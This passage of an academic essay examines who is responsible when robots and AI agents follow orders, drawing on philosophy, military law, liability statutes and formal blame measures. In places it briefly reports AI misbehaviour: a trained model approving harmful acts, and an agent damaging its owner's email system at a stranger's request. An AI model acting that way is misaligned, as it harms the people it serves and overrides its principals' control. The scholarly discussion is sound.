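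It is less clear whether the training gave this model a deferential character. On questions about deferring to authority, the subordinate version's agreement was low because it hedged so much, but it explicitly disagreed only 5 per cent of the time. The requests also came from an ordinary user asking for text, not from a superior ordering an action. The ten companies are a better comparison for a robot in a fleet.

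These results fit the view that a robot's history matters. The same underlying Qwen3.5 model approved the harmful acts in 8.5 or 63.0 per cent of runs, depending on which document its trainers used. The model chose neither document, which looks like a good excuse for the subordinate version. But training also produced the virtuous version's refusals, so if it removes blame for obeying, it presumably removes credit for refusing too. Drilled soldiers raise the same difficulty, and the law counts drill as an excuse only for those who could not easily see that the act was wrong. A trained model may have a better excuse than a soldier, because a recruit has a life and values from before the army to set against the drill.

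### Whom people blame for obeying

*AI in the Sky* (2019), by Bertram Malle, Stuti Thapa Magar and Matthias Scheutz, reports three surveys on how people judge machines in a chain of command. In the scenario, commanders have approved a missile strike on a terrorist compound, but the strike may kill a child. Cancelling it will protect the child but risk a terrorist attack. Some participants read that a human drone pilot made the decision, and others that an AI agent or an autonomous drone did.

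Of those who read about the AI, 72 per cent were comfortable judging a machine, as were 51 per cent of those who read about the autonomous drone. Among these willing participants, more than 80 per cent thought that the agent should launch, whether it was a human or a machine. People blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, but the machine's choice made much less difference to how much they blamed it.

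The researchers' explanation is that people see the pilot as part of a command structure. His superiors' approval helps to justify him if he launches, and he goes against them if he cancels. People less readily see a machine as having superiors in this sense, so approval protects it less from blame, and cancelling looks less like disobedience.

If that is right, the study doesn't show whether an order excuses a robot that people regard as a subordinate. The discretionary robot exists only to take orders, and participants who understood this might treat it more like the pilot. To find out, researchers could describe one robot that answers to a controlling system and another that works alone, and vary whether the first can refuse. The study also left out people who declined to judge a machine. Many of them may hold the instrument view, so the remaining answers probably overstate how willing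 people in general are to blame machines.

Later work suggests that the pattern depends on the situation. *People's judgments of humans and robots in a classic moral dilemma* (2025), by Malle and colleagues, covers 13 studies with 7,670 participants. The studies used versions of the trolley problem, in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save several, and nobody orders the agent to act. People blamed humans less than robots for refusing to make the sacrifice, whereas in the missile story they blamed the human more than the robot for holding back. The researchers suggest that people sympathise with a human who faces an impossible choice, but they call their evidence for this mixed.

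These surveys are direct evidence of who is responsible only if Hellström is right that responsibility is something people assign. They do show what people count as an excuse, and a superior's approval appears to be one. A participant who judges the pilot leniently probably assumes that he trusted the lawyers and commanders above him, or that he would have faced a court martial for refusing. Whether the judging robot has the same excuse depends on whether it trusted the controlling system or had anything to fear from it, and a survey of the public cannot establish that.

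## What the controlling system and the people behind it answer for

If the robot has an excuse, the controlling system that sent it down the aisle may have one too. Superior orders can't be that excuse, because nobody ordered the system to arrange that particular trip. But engineers wrote or trained it just as they did the robot, so anyone who excuses the robot because of how engineers made it has to excuse the controlling system too. Putting a third machine in charge of the controlling system wouldn't change this, since engineers would have made that one as well.

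Hew, who compared rule-following robots to mousetraps, thinks this regress ends with people, who keep all the responsibility. If Pereboom is right about Professor Plum, it doesn't end with them, because causes outside their control excuse them too. The regress might also lead to people who are responsible for other things but not for this broken leg, because they neither foresaw it nor had any control over it.

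List would reject the regress at its first step, because on his view a controlling system with the moral judgement, knowledge and control he requires would be responsible, whoever built it. Software that only schedules deliveries falls far short of those requirements, so if anyone is responsible for its orders, it has to be a person.

### How a responsibility gap arises

The term "responsibility gap" comes from a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, *The responsibility gap*. He starts with how people ordinarily divide responsibility for a machine between its maker and its operator. The maker's manual specifies what the machine will do. If the machine does that and someone gets hurt, the operator is responsible, because she knew what it would do. If it does something else, the maker is responsible. For example, a man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the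 candle exploded, its maker is.

This division is hard to apply to machines that learn. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The lift had changed its own settings after leaving the factory, and the maker could not have predicted the delay.

The controlling system in the warehouse could go wrong in the same way. Suppose it has learned from six months of deliveries that aisle five is empty at 3 p.m., so it sends robots through at full speed. This week the firm moved the restocking shift to that time. No engineer wrote a rule about aisle five, and the manual didn't require the firm to report shift changes.

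Matthias sees no responsibility gap when engineers write a program line by line, because they can inspect every line and are responsible for any error. They have less control over a trained neural network, which they can only test. If the network keeps learning while in use, those tests go out of date, and it has to make mistakes to improve.

Matthias doesn't think statistics help. He argues that even if 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best, errors can still happen, so the figure doesn't settle who is responsible. This is the weakest part of his case, because a firm that knows one trip in a million ends in a collision can decide whether to accept that risk, even if it can't predict which trip it will be. It can also lower the risk by capping the robots' speed. Matthias answers that modern societies need learning machines because simpler ones can't handle the work. That may be true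 of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, one of his examples, but a warehouse can close an aisle while someone is kneeling in it.

### Responsibility for taking a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, defines the gap more exactly. A gap exists when a machine that can decide and act, but cannot be responsible, does something for which nobody is responsible, although a human who did the same thing would be. On this definition, Pereboom's view produces no gaps, because it would excuse the human too. Himmelreich notes that his definition also covers what animals do, and he hesitates to say that gaps are always a moral problem.

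His main argument is that military commanders have enough control to be responsible even when a weapon chooses its own targets. A commander controls an outcome, he says, if there is an order she can give such that:

- if she gave it, the outcome would occur; and
- if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur.

Both must hold in all relevantly similar situations, and not just in the actual one.

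Suppose a shift manager switches on the fleet at six in the morning, and a robot hits the worker at three. On most similar days nobody would have got hurt, so the manager did not control whether this worker broke her leg, but she did control whether there were robots in the aisles that might hit someone. Himmelreich calls this a probabilistic outcome, and he argues that control over it meets the control condition. The manager can then be answerable for taking the risk.

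Himmelreich compares the manager to a killer who has two victims at his mercy and uses a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer has no control over which of them dies, but he is clearly responsible. Unlike the killer, the manager doesn't want anyone to get hurt, so Himmelreich adds the example of a mountain rescue commander who sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows the attempt is risky. It fails, and the climber and one ranger die. The commander has to justify the decision and may owe an apology. Whether she is also to blame depends on factors such as her evidence and whether she was reckless.

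Like Porter, Himmelreich separates having to answer for a decision from being to blame for it, so his argument narrows the gap without settling whom to blame. He also denies that a commander is responsible for the particular bombing, which oddly suggests that two managers who ran equally dangerous fleets are responsible for the same thing, even if only one of the fleets hurt anyone. The worker might reasonably want someone to answer for what happened to her leg, not only for an accident rate. Other philosophers hold people answerable for a particular outcome they could not control by tracing it to an earlier choice they could control, as most people do with Hart's drunken sea captain.

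The controlling system meets this definition of control over the trip down aisle five better than the manager does, because the robot goes if the system orders it to and otherwise stays put. A thermostat has the same kind of control over a boiler, so such control can't be sufficient for responsibility, and Himmelreich calls it only a partial ground. If the controlling system is a machine that cannot be responsible, his argument applies instead to whoever chose to put it in charge.

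That person must also have had a real choice. Suppose a timer would have started the fleet at five past six if the manager had not. The robots would have been running whatever she did, so she doesn't meet the second half of the definition. Himmelreich avoids such cases by assuming that no two people in a hierarchy control the same thing, but in a real firm they often do. His definition is only a sufficient condition, so the manager may still have had control without meeting it.

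The data the controlling system had about the worker also affects what each person has to answer for. If ceiling cameras showed her and the software never checked them, the designers have to explain why. If there were no cameras, the firm has to explain why it ran fast robots in aisles where people work. If the software normally checks the cameras but a manager switched the check off to get through the Christmas orders, the manager has far more to explain than anyone else.

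### Pressing the start button

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that human control lies in the decision to switch the machine on. He imagines a factory where robots build cars unaided once someone presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots change the design to do without it. Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to hold the person who pressed the button responsible for everything that results, since she could not have foreseen the change. But he denies that the robots decided anything, because they were executing a program that allowed them to adapt.

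People respond to outside signals too, but Calderonio replies that people can ignore them. You can stay in bed after an alarm clock wakes you, whereas the factory has to run once someone has pressed the button. He doesn't think a built-in ability to refuse would change this, since a refusal would only carry out the will of the programmer who added that ability. He would presumably give the judging robot no credit for turning down an order.

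Calderonio then returns to Sparrow's commander, who activates an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong people. The commander could have left it switched off, and he could foresee that a weapon acting on its own might make mistakes. Calderonio concludes that we can blame the commander. He thinks such reasoning may narrow the responsibility gap even if it doesn't entirely close it.

In the warehouse, the controlling system presses the robot's button, but a person first had to press the controlling system's button. Calderonio's argument therefore makes that person responsible, however many machines come in between. This ends the regress, but it may end it with the wrong person. He reasons that nothing would have happened without the button, but the same is true of the electrician who wired the building. If a cleaner starts the fleet every morning because the switch is next to the door, the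 managers who chose to run the fleet still made the important decision. Responsibility seems to depend on who could foresee the danger and had the power to do something about it.

A person may also press the button long before the system acts. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied AI agents running on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that by default prompts an agent every thirty minutes to check whether anything needs doing. Somebody set the agent up, so Calderonio can still point to someone who pressed a button. But that person may have pressed it months earlier with a different task in mind, which makes it harder to argue that she could have foreseen what the agent did.

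### The party that accepts the order

Himmelreich and Calderonio both look for the person who started the chain of events. Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, instead makes whoever receives a request responsible for acting on it, which he calls the Downstream Principle. He uses promise theory, which describes a system of independent parts by what each part undertakes to do. Its basic rule is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. For example, someone who throws a ball can't make the other person catch it, so whether it gets caught is up to the catcher.

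Burgess applies this to AI agents, which he describes as software wrapped around a language model. If the model recommends a harmful command and the surrounding software runs it, the software is responsible for accepting the recommendation, however bad it was. He limits this to agents that make their own decisions and says the rest are fully determined by their users.

By this principle, the judging robot is responsible for accepting the order to drive on, while the remote-driven and rule-bound robots are not. The discretionary robot is responsible at most for its choice of route, because it cannot refuse a confirmed order.

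However, the controlling system also receives reports from the robot. When the discretionary robot reports an obstacle, the controlling system confirms the order anyway. If the controlling system makes decisions of its own in Burgess's sense, it is responsible for how it responded to the report. This helps an investigator identify the step at which a different response would have saved the worker's leg.

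The principle is less useful for assigning blame. A spam filter can reject a message, but nobody thinks this makes it blameworthy for letting one through. Burgess means causal and legal responsibility, and his "autonomous" agents must make their own decisions but need not understand what an injury is. The principle also seems wrong for people if we take it to excuse whoever gave the order, since someone who hires a killer is just as guilty even though the killer could have refused.

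Burgess holds that an agent's owner keeps the ultimate responsibility for it, and that evidence of negligent policies could shift the balance of blame. That seems right, but the Downstream Principle doesn't seem to support it. If the robot is responsible because it could have refused, the principle alone gives no reason to hold the firm responsible too. Burgess also expects people to treat AI agents first as artefacts, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals, which would make the owner's responsibility look more like a parent's.

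### Is a weapon a subordinate?

The law already has a way of holding people responsible for what others do under their command. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, a military or civilian superior can be guilty of crimes that she did not order. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, lists its three elements:

1. There is a relationship of superior and subordinate.
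2. The superior knew of the subordinate's crimes, or the law treats her as if she had known.
3. She failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them.

Some lawyers want to apply this doctrine to autonomous weapons. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias argue that a commander controls such a weapon much as she controls soldiers, since she can withdraw it, replace it or restrict where it operates. Spadaro answers that she can do all this with any weapon, including a rifle, which nobody considers a subordinate. The doctrine requires a relationship between people. Commanders assume that the soldiers they train have common sense and a basic morality, and can threaten them with punishment if training fails.

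Spadaro also argues that the doctrine applies only if the subordinate has committed a crime, including its mental element, and that a machine cannot have a guilty mind. Buchan and Tsagourias think the outward act, such as an attack on civilians, is enough. Spadaro adds that a commander who can't punish a weapon or hand it over to prosecutors lacks the control the doctrine requires. This argument seems less persuasive, because the International Criminal Court defines this control as the ability to prevent *or* repress crimes, and a commander can prevent an attack by switching the weapon off.

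The court tries only human beings, so it could not find the controlling system guilty as a superior, even if the robot counted as its subordinate. Spadaro allows, however, that if a programmer or operator uses a weapon to commit a crime, that person's own superior may be responsible under the doctrine for failing to prevent it.

Her objection is less damaging to the moral idea behind the doctrine. A manager who knows that the robots often ignore people, and does nothing about it, is to blame whether a robot is more like an employee or a faulty forklift. We can blame the manager without first proving that the robot committed a crime. Spadaro herself thinks the doctrine remains useful for working out what superiors must do to prevent war crimes. The doctrine may also be open to revision. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, discuss adapting command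 responsibility and the rules on accessories to cover crimes that involve AI.

### How command feels

Psychologists have studied whether people see the commander of a machine as responsible, and whether commanders feel responsible themselves. Oimann and Salatino (2024), in *Command responsibility in military AI contexts*, use this research to test the doctrine of command responsibility. They conclude that its theoretical basis looks robust, and that the concerns about applying it in practice are serious but not enough to rule it out.

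Some of the evidence favours extending it. Markus Kneer and Markus Christen gave Sparrow's story of the bombed soldiers to people in Japan, Germany and the United States. German and American participants held the commander more responsible for sending an autonomous aircraft than for sending a human pilot, while Japanese participants held him equally responsible. In another study that Oimann and Salatino cite, by Emilie Caspar and colleagues, people playing commanders rated themselves more responsible when they gave orders to a robot than to a human.

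But Kneer and Christen's participants still considered the robot's commander less responsible than a human pilot who carried out the bombing. So when a machine replaces the pilot, some of the responsibility seems to disappear instead of passing up to the commander. Participants may have assigned it to the machine, which they were quite willing to hold responsible.

Experiments on human hierarchies are more worrying. Caspar and colleagues found in 2018 that giving orders and taking orders both weaken the sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of an action. They measured it by asking people how much time passed between an action and its effect. People judge this interval to be shorter when they acted themselves than when something else moved them.

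These findings don't rule out holding commanders responsible. Oimann and Salatino point out that people already hold human commanders responsible despite such findings, and a driver who feels that the car did the speeding is still to blame for it. The findings matter more for prevention. A manager who doesn't feel that the fleet's trips are her doing may watch them less carefully, and the firm can foresee that too.

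### Crime and compensation

Criminal law also treats people as having committed a crime themselves if they get an innocent agent to do it, such as a small child or a nurse who doesn't know that the medicine is poison. International law has a similar rule called indirect perpetration, which Spadaro distinguishes from command responsibility because it covers people who use someone else as a tool. The murderer in Asimov's novel used his two robots in much this way. A court might not need the innocent agent rule to hold him responsible, though, because robots aren't persons in law and the court could treat them like any other murder weapon.

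Either way, the person behind the act must have had a guilty mind to be liable, and nobody at the firm wanted the leg to be broken. War crimes law has the same limit. According to *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), it excludes accidents with military AI that involve no human intent or knowledge. Ordinary criminal law covers a little more. Asaro (2016) notes in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* that operators can be criminally liable if they took a foreseeable risk serious enough to count as criminal negligence.

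Civil law can require payment even when no one had a guilty mind. Asaro explains that it has trouble with autonomous machines because they are unpredictable and cause harm without being legal persons who could owe anything. One remedy is strict liability, which already applies to people who keep tigers. Another is joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the whole sum from whichever liable party can afford it. Asaro worries that strict liability could discourage companies from making useful machines. Joint and several liability could lead manufacturers to stop customers from modifying their products.

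The European Union has since adopted Product Liability Directive 2024/2853, which treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not at fault. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so a fleet already running would normally come under the older rules. The worker would still have to show that the robot or the controlling system was defective and that the defect caused her injury, although courts can presume the defect or the causal link in some cases.

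California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, deals with the regress more directly. A company sued over harm involving an AI system it developed, modified or used may not defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still argue that its product didn't cause the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it. The robotics company therefore could not defeat a claim just by arguing that the controlling system acted independently, but Matthias's point about unpredictability might still help it.

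These laws leave open whether anyone owes the worker more than money.

### When agents prompt one another

In the warehouse, one machine directs another, but AI agents often have no such fixed order. In one study, twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts and control of their own computers. In some cases, the agents could also talk to one another. Shapira and colleagues, who ran the study, argue that accountability becomes harder to trace when one agent's action sets off another's and the second affects a person.

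Responsibility was already hard to trace with one agent. After an agent damaged its owner's email system at somebody else's request, Shapira and colleagues listed five parties that might be at fault: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers who gave the agent such wide powers, and the company that trained the model. They don't choose between them, and they use "responsibility" only for people and institutions, so they don't claim that the agent was morally at fault. Calderonio would presumably look for whoever activated the agent, while Burgess would start with the agent because it accepted the request.

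Another of their cases is relevant to orders that a superior confirms. Two agents examined a suspicious message and correctly agreed that it was fraudulent. But both had relied on the account that the sender claimed to have taken over, so their agreement was weak evidence.

The discretionary robot could get a worthless confirmation in the same way. It reports an obstacle and requests confirmation before continuing. The controlling system's map shows a clear aisle because the same robot drove through an hour ago, so the system confirms the order. Each machine has relied on the other, and neither has checked whether anyone is there now. If different companies had built the two machines, each might have tested its own product properly without anyone testing the two together. The logistics firm would then have the most to answer for, because it connected the machines and let them run in an aisle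 where people work.

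## Ways of calculating each party's share

Saying that the logistics firm is the most responsible party means comparing amounts of responsibility. Computer scientists have proposed several ways to calculate those amounts. Only some of them require the parties' shares to add up to a fixed total.

### Is there only so much responsibility to go round?

Compensation has a fixed total. If the injury costs the worker $40,000, she should receive $40,000 however many parties pay, so when one pays more, the others pay less. People often talk about blame in the same way, as when a manager offers to take his share of it.

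But one person's blame doesn't seem to reduce another's. Suppose two strangers, each unaware of the other, put a fatal dose of poison in the same man's coffee. If only one of them had done it, she would be fully responsible for his death, and it would be odd if she became half as responsible because someone else poisoned him too. Some philosophers therefore think it is a fallacy to assume that responsibility has a fixed total. On their view, a person's responsibility depends on what she did, knew and controlled, not on how many other people are responsible.

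It may be different if each stranger puts in half a fatal dose. Neither dose would have killed him alone, so one could argue that each poisoner is less responsible than a lone killer because each contributed less to the death. The same reason would apply if the other half had got into the coffee by an accident that was nobody's fault.

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, doesn't split responsibility either. He proposes holding every agent in a network that causes a harm fully responsible, unless something overrides that default. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, describe a different objection to splitting, from the philosopher David Cooper. He compared some groups to a stew whose flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so that no ingredient accounts for a particular amount of it. He thought such a group may be to blame even though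 we cannot divide the blame among its members.

### The blocked exit

The formulas are easier to compare using a simpler example than the aisle. A fire breaks out in the warehouse, and the controlling system orders a robot to park across a fire exit. The robot obeys, and a worker still inside can't get out and breathes in smoke. In a second version, the system sends a single order to two robots and both park across the exit, although either would have blocked it alone. The robots go there only if the system orders them to, and they can refuse unless otherwise stated.

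Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how close the outcome came to depending on each party's action. They define a party's degree of responsibility as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on what that party did. If the party's action didn't cause the outcome, the score is 0.

Their example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, any one of the six could have changed the result, so k is 0 and each of them scores 1. If the winner gets all eleven votes, five other people would have to switch sides before any one voter could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

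With one robot at the exit, the worker would have escaped if the system had not given the order or if the robot had refused it, so the system and the robot each score 1. With two robots, the system still scores 1. But if only one robot had refused, the other would still have blocked the exit. A robot's refusal makes a difference only with one other change, the other robot's refusal, so each robot scores 1/2.

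These scores add up to 2 in both versions and to 6 for the six decisive voters, so they are not shares of a total.

The formula gives strange results for the poisoners. Two people who each use a fatal dose score 1/2, while two who each use half a fatal dose score 1, because then either could have saved the man by holding back. If the exit were so wide that it took both robots to block it, each robot's score would also rise from 1/2 to 1. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also cite a principle of American tort law that a defendant's responsibility doesn't shrink just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. Criticality is still useful to engineers, who want to avoid designs in which one part's failure can cause a disaster.

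The score also applies to an event rather than a party. If the controlling system had sent each robot a separate order, each order would score only 1/2, even though the system would have behaved just as badly.

### Adding what each party believed

Chockler and Halpern define a second measure, the degree of blame, which depends on what the agent believed before it acted. They multiply the agent's degree of responsibility in each situation it thought possible by the probability it assigned to that situation, then add up the results.

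Suppose the single robot assigns a 10 per cent chance to someone being inside. If someone is, its degree of responsibility for trapping them is 1. If nobody is, its degree of responsibility is 0. Its degree of blame is therefore 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. The controlling system has ceiling cameras and assigns a 90 per cent chance, so its degree of blame is 0.9. The two degrees of blame add up to 1 only by coincidence. If the robot had also assigned a 90 per cent chance, both would have been 0.9.

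Degree of blame removes some of the effects of luck. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, but only one has live ammunition and none of them knows who it is. The marksman with live ammunition has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks he is as likely as anyone else to have it, each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

An agent could lower its score by not looking, so Chockler and Halpern let us calculate the score from the beliefs it should have had. A doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects scores 0 on his actual beliefs, but much higher if he should have read the warnings and checked the patient's blood pressure. A robot that had a working heat camera and didn't use it might likewise deserve the same 0.9 as the system, though the formula can't determine what the robot should have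 believed.

### Splitting a fixed total

The Shapley value splits a fixed total. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953, and *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) explains that its original purpose was to divide a financial surplus fairly among the producers who jointly created it. To apply it to the exit, we list every order in which the parties could arrive one at a time. A party's share is the fraction of those orders in which the exit becomes blocked when that party arrives.

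With the system and one robot, there are two possible orders. Whichever party comes second completes the blockage, so each gets a share of 1/2. With two robots, there are six orders.

| Order of arrival | Who completes the blockage |
|---|---|
| System, robot 1, robot 2 | Robot 1 |
| System, robot 2, robot 1 | Robot 2 |
| Robot 1, system, robot 2 | System |
| Robot 2, system, robot 1 | System |
| Robot 1, robot 2, system | System |
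| Robot 2, robot 1, system | System |

The system completes the blockage in four of the six orderings, so its share is 2/3. Each robot completes it in one, so each robot's share is 1/6. The orderings are used only for the calculation, since in the warehouse the system's command always comes first.

Researchers still use the Shapley value to allocate responsibility. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites several schemes that do so, including one that models what each agent knows.

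Friedenberg and Halpern defend it by setting out three conditions for dividing a group's blame:

- *Efficiency*: the members' shares add up to the blame for the whole group.
- *Symmetry*: renaming the members doesn't change their shares.
- *Strong monotonicity*: if a member adds at least as much to the blame of every possible subgroup in one scenario as in another, its share is at least as large in the first.

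A theorem H. P. Young proved in 1985 implies that only the Shapley value meets all three conditions. This is a good argument for anyone who already accepts efficiency, but efficiency assumes a fixed total to divide. Friedenberg and Halpern note that Cooper would probably reject that assumption, and so should anyone who thinks both poisoners are fully responsible.

Efficiency also makes the shares depend on how many parties we count. Suppose we describe the controlling system as two programs, a planner and a dispatcher, both of which were needed to send the single robot. The planner, the dispatcher and the robot would each get 1/3, so the robot's share would fall from 1/2 even though nothing in the warehouse had changed. A company could therefore reduce everyone's share by listing more participants. Chockler and Halpern's formula avoids this problem because all three would score 1.

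### Alternatives and their cost

A robot that could have driven away at no cost to itself seems more blameworthy than one that would have lost something by refusing, but the simple Shapley split treats them alike. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what an agent did with each thing it could have done instead. For any one alternative, the degree of blameworthiness is

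δ × (N − extra cost) / N

Here δ is how much less likely the harm would have been under the alternative, judged by the agent's beliefs or by those it should have had. The extra cost is how much more the alternative would have cost the agent than what it did, or zero if the alternative would have cost less. N is a number larger than any of the costs. The agent's overall score is its highest score across all the alternatives.

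The robot that estimates a 10 per cent chance of someone being inside could reduce the chance of a person being trapped from 0.1 to 0 by refusing, so δ is 0.1. If refusing has an extra cost of 20 and N is 100, the robot's score is 0.1 × 80/100 = 0.08. If N is 25, cost has more weight and the score falls to 0.02. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective. They include it because of cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Tom's death depended entirely on Bob's choice, but people don't usually blame Bob for it.

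A robot that can only obey scores 0, even if it is certain that someone is inside, because the formula has no alternative to compare with obeying. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner don't discuss such a robot, since they set aside the dispute over free will and assume agents always have choices, but the result follows directly from their definition.

The formula can still give Jones a high score in Frankfurt's story. Jones can't avoid the action, because Black would force him, but he doesn't know about Black and so believes he had an alternative. A robot that knew the system would override any refusal would score 0, even if it was happy to block the exit. Sartorio would presumably object, since she thinks a person can be blameworthy while knowing she had no alternative.

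The two-robot version is a bigger problem for this method. If each robot expects the other to obey, each believes that refusing would make no difference, so δ is 0 and both score 0. Friedenberg and Halpern describe the same problem with a hundred fishermen at a lake where the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so each scores close to 0, although the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

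They solve this by scoring each group on what its members could have achieved by coordinating and how much they would have had to sacrifice to do so, then using the Shapley value to divide the largest group's score among its members. Suppose the system and both robots put the chance that someone is inside at 90 per cent, refusing requires no sacrifice, and the robots can talk to each other by radio. The system could have kept the exit clear by itself, and so could the two robots together, but neither robot could have done it alone. The system then gets 0.6 and each robot 0.15, for a total of 0.9. If the robots have no way to coordinate, they get almost nothing and the system gets nearly all of the 0.9.

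A member's share of the blame can rise even when the group's options are less effective. Friedenberg and Halpern imagine a committee of seven that fails to pass a bill because five members vote no. One of the five believes that members can win over their colleagues by applying social pressure. Given her beliefs, the group's blame score is about 0.390 and her own is about 0.073. If she thinks pressure works less well, the group's score falls to 0.317 but hers rises to 0.079, because her own vote matters more when the group can do less by other means.

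In the fire, though, the machines don't share one set of beliefs. Friedenberg and Halpern say it is unclear what a group's beliefs would be, and they allow each member's score to be based on that member's own beliefs. If the system puts the chance at 90 per cent and the robots put it at 10 per cent, the system still gets 0.6, but each robot gets only about 0.017. The scores are no longer shares of a single total, so even this method has a fixed sum only after somebody decides whose beliefs to use.

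### When no single party could have prevented the harm

Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Higher-Order Responsibility*, give a yes-or-no test instead of a number. A party is responsible for a harm only if it could have taken an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the others did afterwards.

In Jiang and Naumov's main example, two factories on a river each have 20 kilograms of a pollutant, and 15 kilograms are enough to kill the fish. Factory A decides first whether to dump its waste, and factory B decides next, knowing what A did. If A holds back and B dumps, B is responsible, because it could have saved the fish. If A dumps, B isn't responsible, because it can no longer save them. A isn't responsible either, because if it had held back, B could still have dumped its own waste and killed the fish. Jiang and Naumov call this a responsibility gap.

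But A could have prevented the gap by holding back, because B would then have been responsible for any dead fish. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible, meaning responsible for nobody being responsible in the ordinary way. If a third factory decides after the other two, there can also be a gap at the second order, and A is then third-order responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents each act once, in turn, and harm results, at least one of them is responsible at order n or lower.

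The controlling system could have guaranteed that the exit stayed clear by issuing no command. It is therefore responsible in the ordinary way, so there is no responsibility gap and neither robot is responsible at any order. If we exclude the system because it cannot bear responsibility, the robot that parked first is in the same position as factory A.

The idea is more useful for finding a responsible person. Jiang and Naumov give the example of a conference paper that nobody reviewed. If the chair never assigned it to anyone, no reviewer is at fault, but the chair is second-order responsible. The theorem doesn't rule out the kind of gap that worries Matthias, because it shows only that somebody had a certain power, not that they could have foreseen what would happen. Jiang and Naumov distinguish their subject from the debate over whether AI systems are moral agents.

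### What the numbers leave out

The table gives the scores for both versions. For the two measures that depend on beliefs, it assumes that the system puts the chance of someone being inside at 90 per cent, that each robot puts it at 10 per cent and expects any other robot to obey, and that refusing has no drawbacks.

| Measure | One robot: system | One robot: robot | Two robots: system | Two robots: each robot |
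|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Degree of blame | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Individual blameworthiness | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

None of these numbers shows that a machine is a moral agent. If a stack of pallets had fallen across the exit, its fall would have a degree of responsibility of 1. Chockler and Halpern apply their measure to the states of a computer program and say they left out intentions and alternative actions "by design". In another of their examples, a child who pulls a gun's trigger out of curiosity and kills his father has a degree of responsibility of 1 but may have a degree of blame of 0. The measures that use beliefs and alternatives exclude the pallets, but not a route planner that stores a probability and a list of options without understanding what smoke does to a person.

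Even among parties that can be blamed, the exact numbers may not mean much. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* suggests that a value may have no meaning of its own but can still be used to rank causes by relevance. In the table, the system never ranks below a robot, but it could if the robot knew more, for example from hearing someone shout behind the door.

All four measures give a robot a lower score or a smaller share when a second robot makes it replaceable. With ten robots at the exit, each would have a degree of responsibility of 1/10 and a Shapley value of 1/110, while the system's Shapley value would rise to 10/11. Yet each of the ten would have done the same thing as the single robot. If the robots could make judgments and all knew about the worker, it would be a poor excuse for one of them to say that the other nine would have blocked the exit anyway.

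Ordinary judgements don't settle whether replaceability should count. *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg, 2023) reports three experiments in which people held someone more responsible the harder that person would have been to replace. But *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) notes that people sometimes hold individuals responsible even when their contribution made no relevant difference to the outcome. *Responsibility for influencing others* (Hu, Gerstenberg and Wu, 2026) reports that people assign more responsibility to those who can influence others, and more still if they knew about their influence. Counting influence would increase the controlling system's share even with a single robot, where the Shapley value divides responsibility equally.

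Existing theories of causation may not settle each party's share either. In *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that the leading theories can't capture the causal differences that matter when we judge people's contributions to an outcome. Replaceability seems a particularly bad guide to blame in a fleet, because the firm can make any robot replaceable by buying another. The purchase would lower the first robot's score without changing anything that robot knew, wanted or did.
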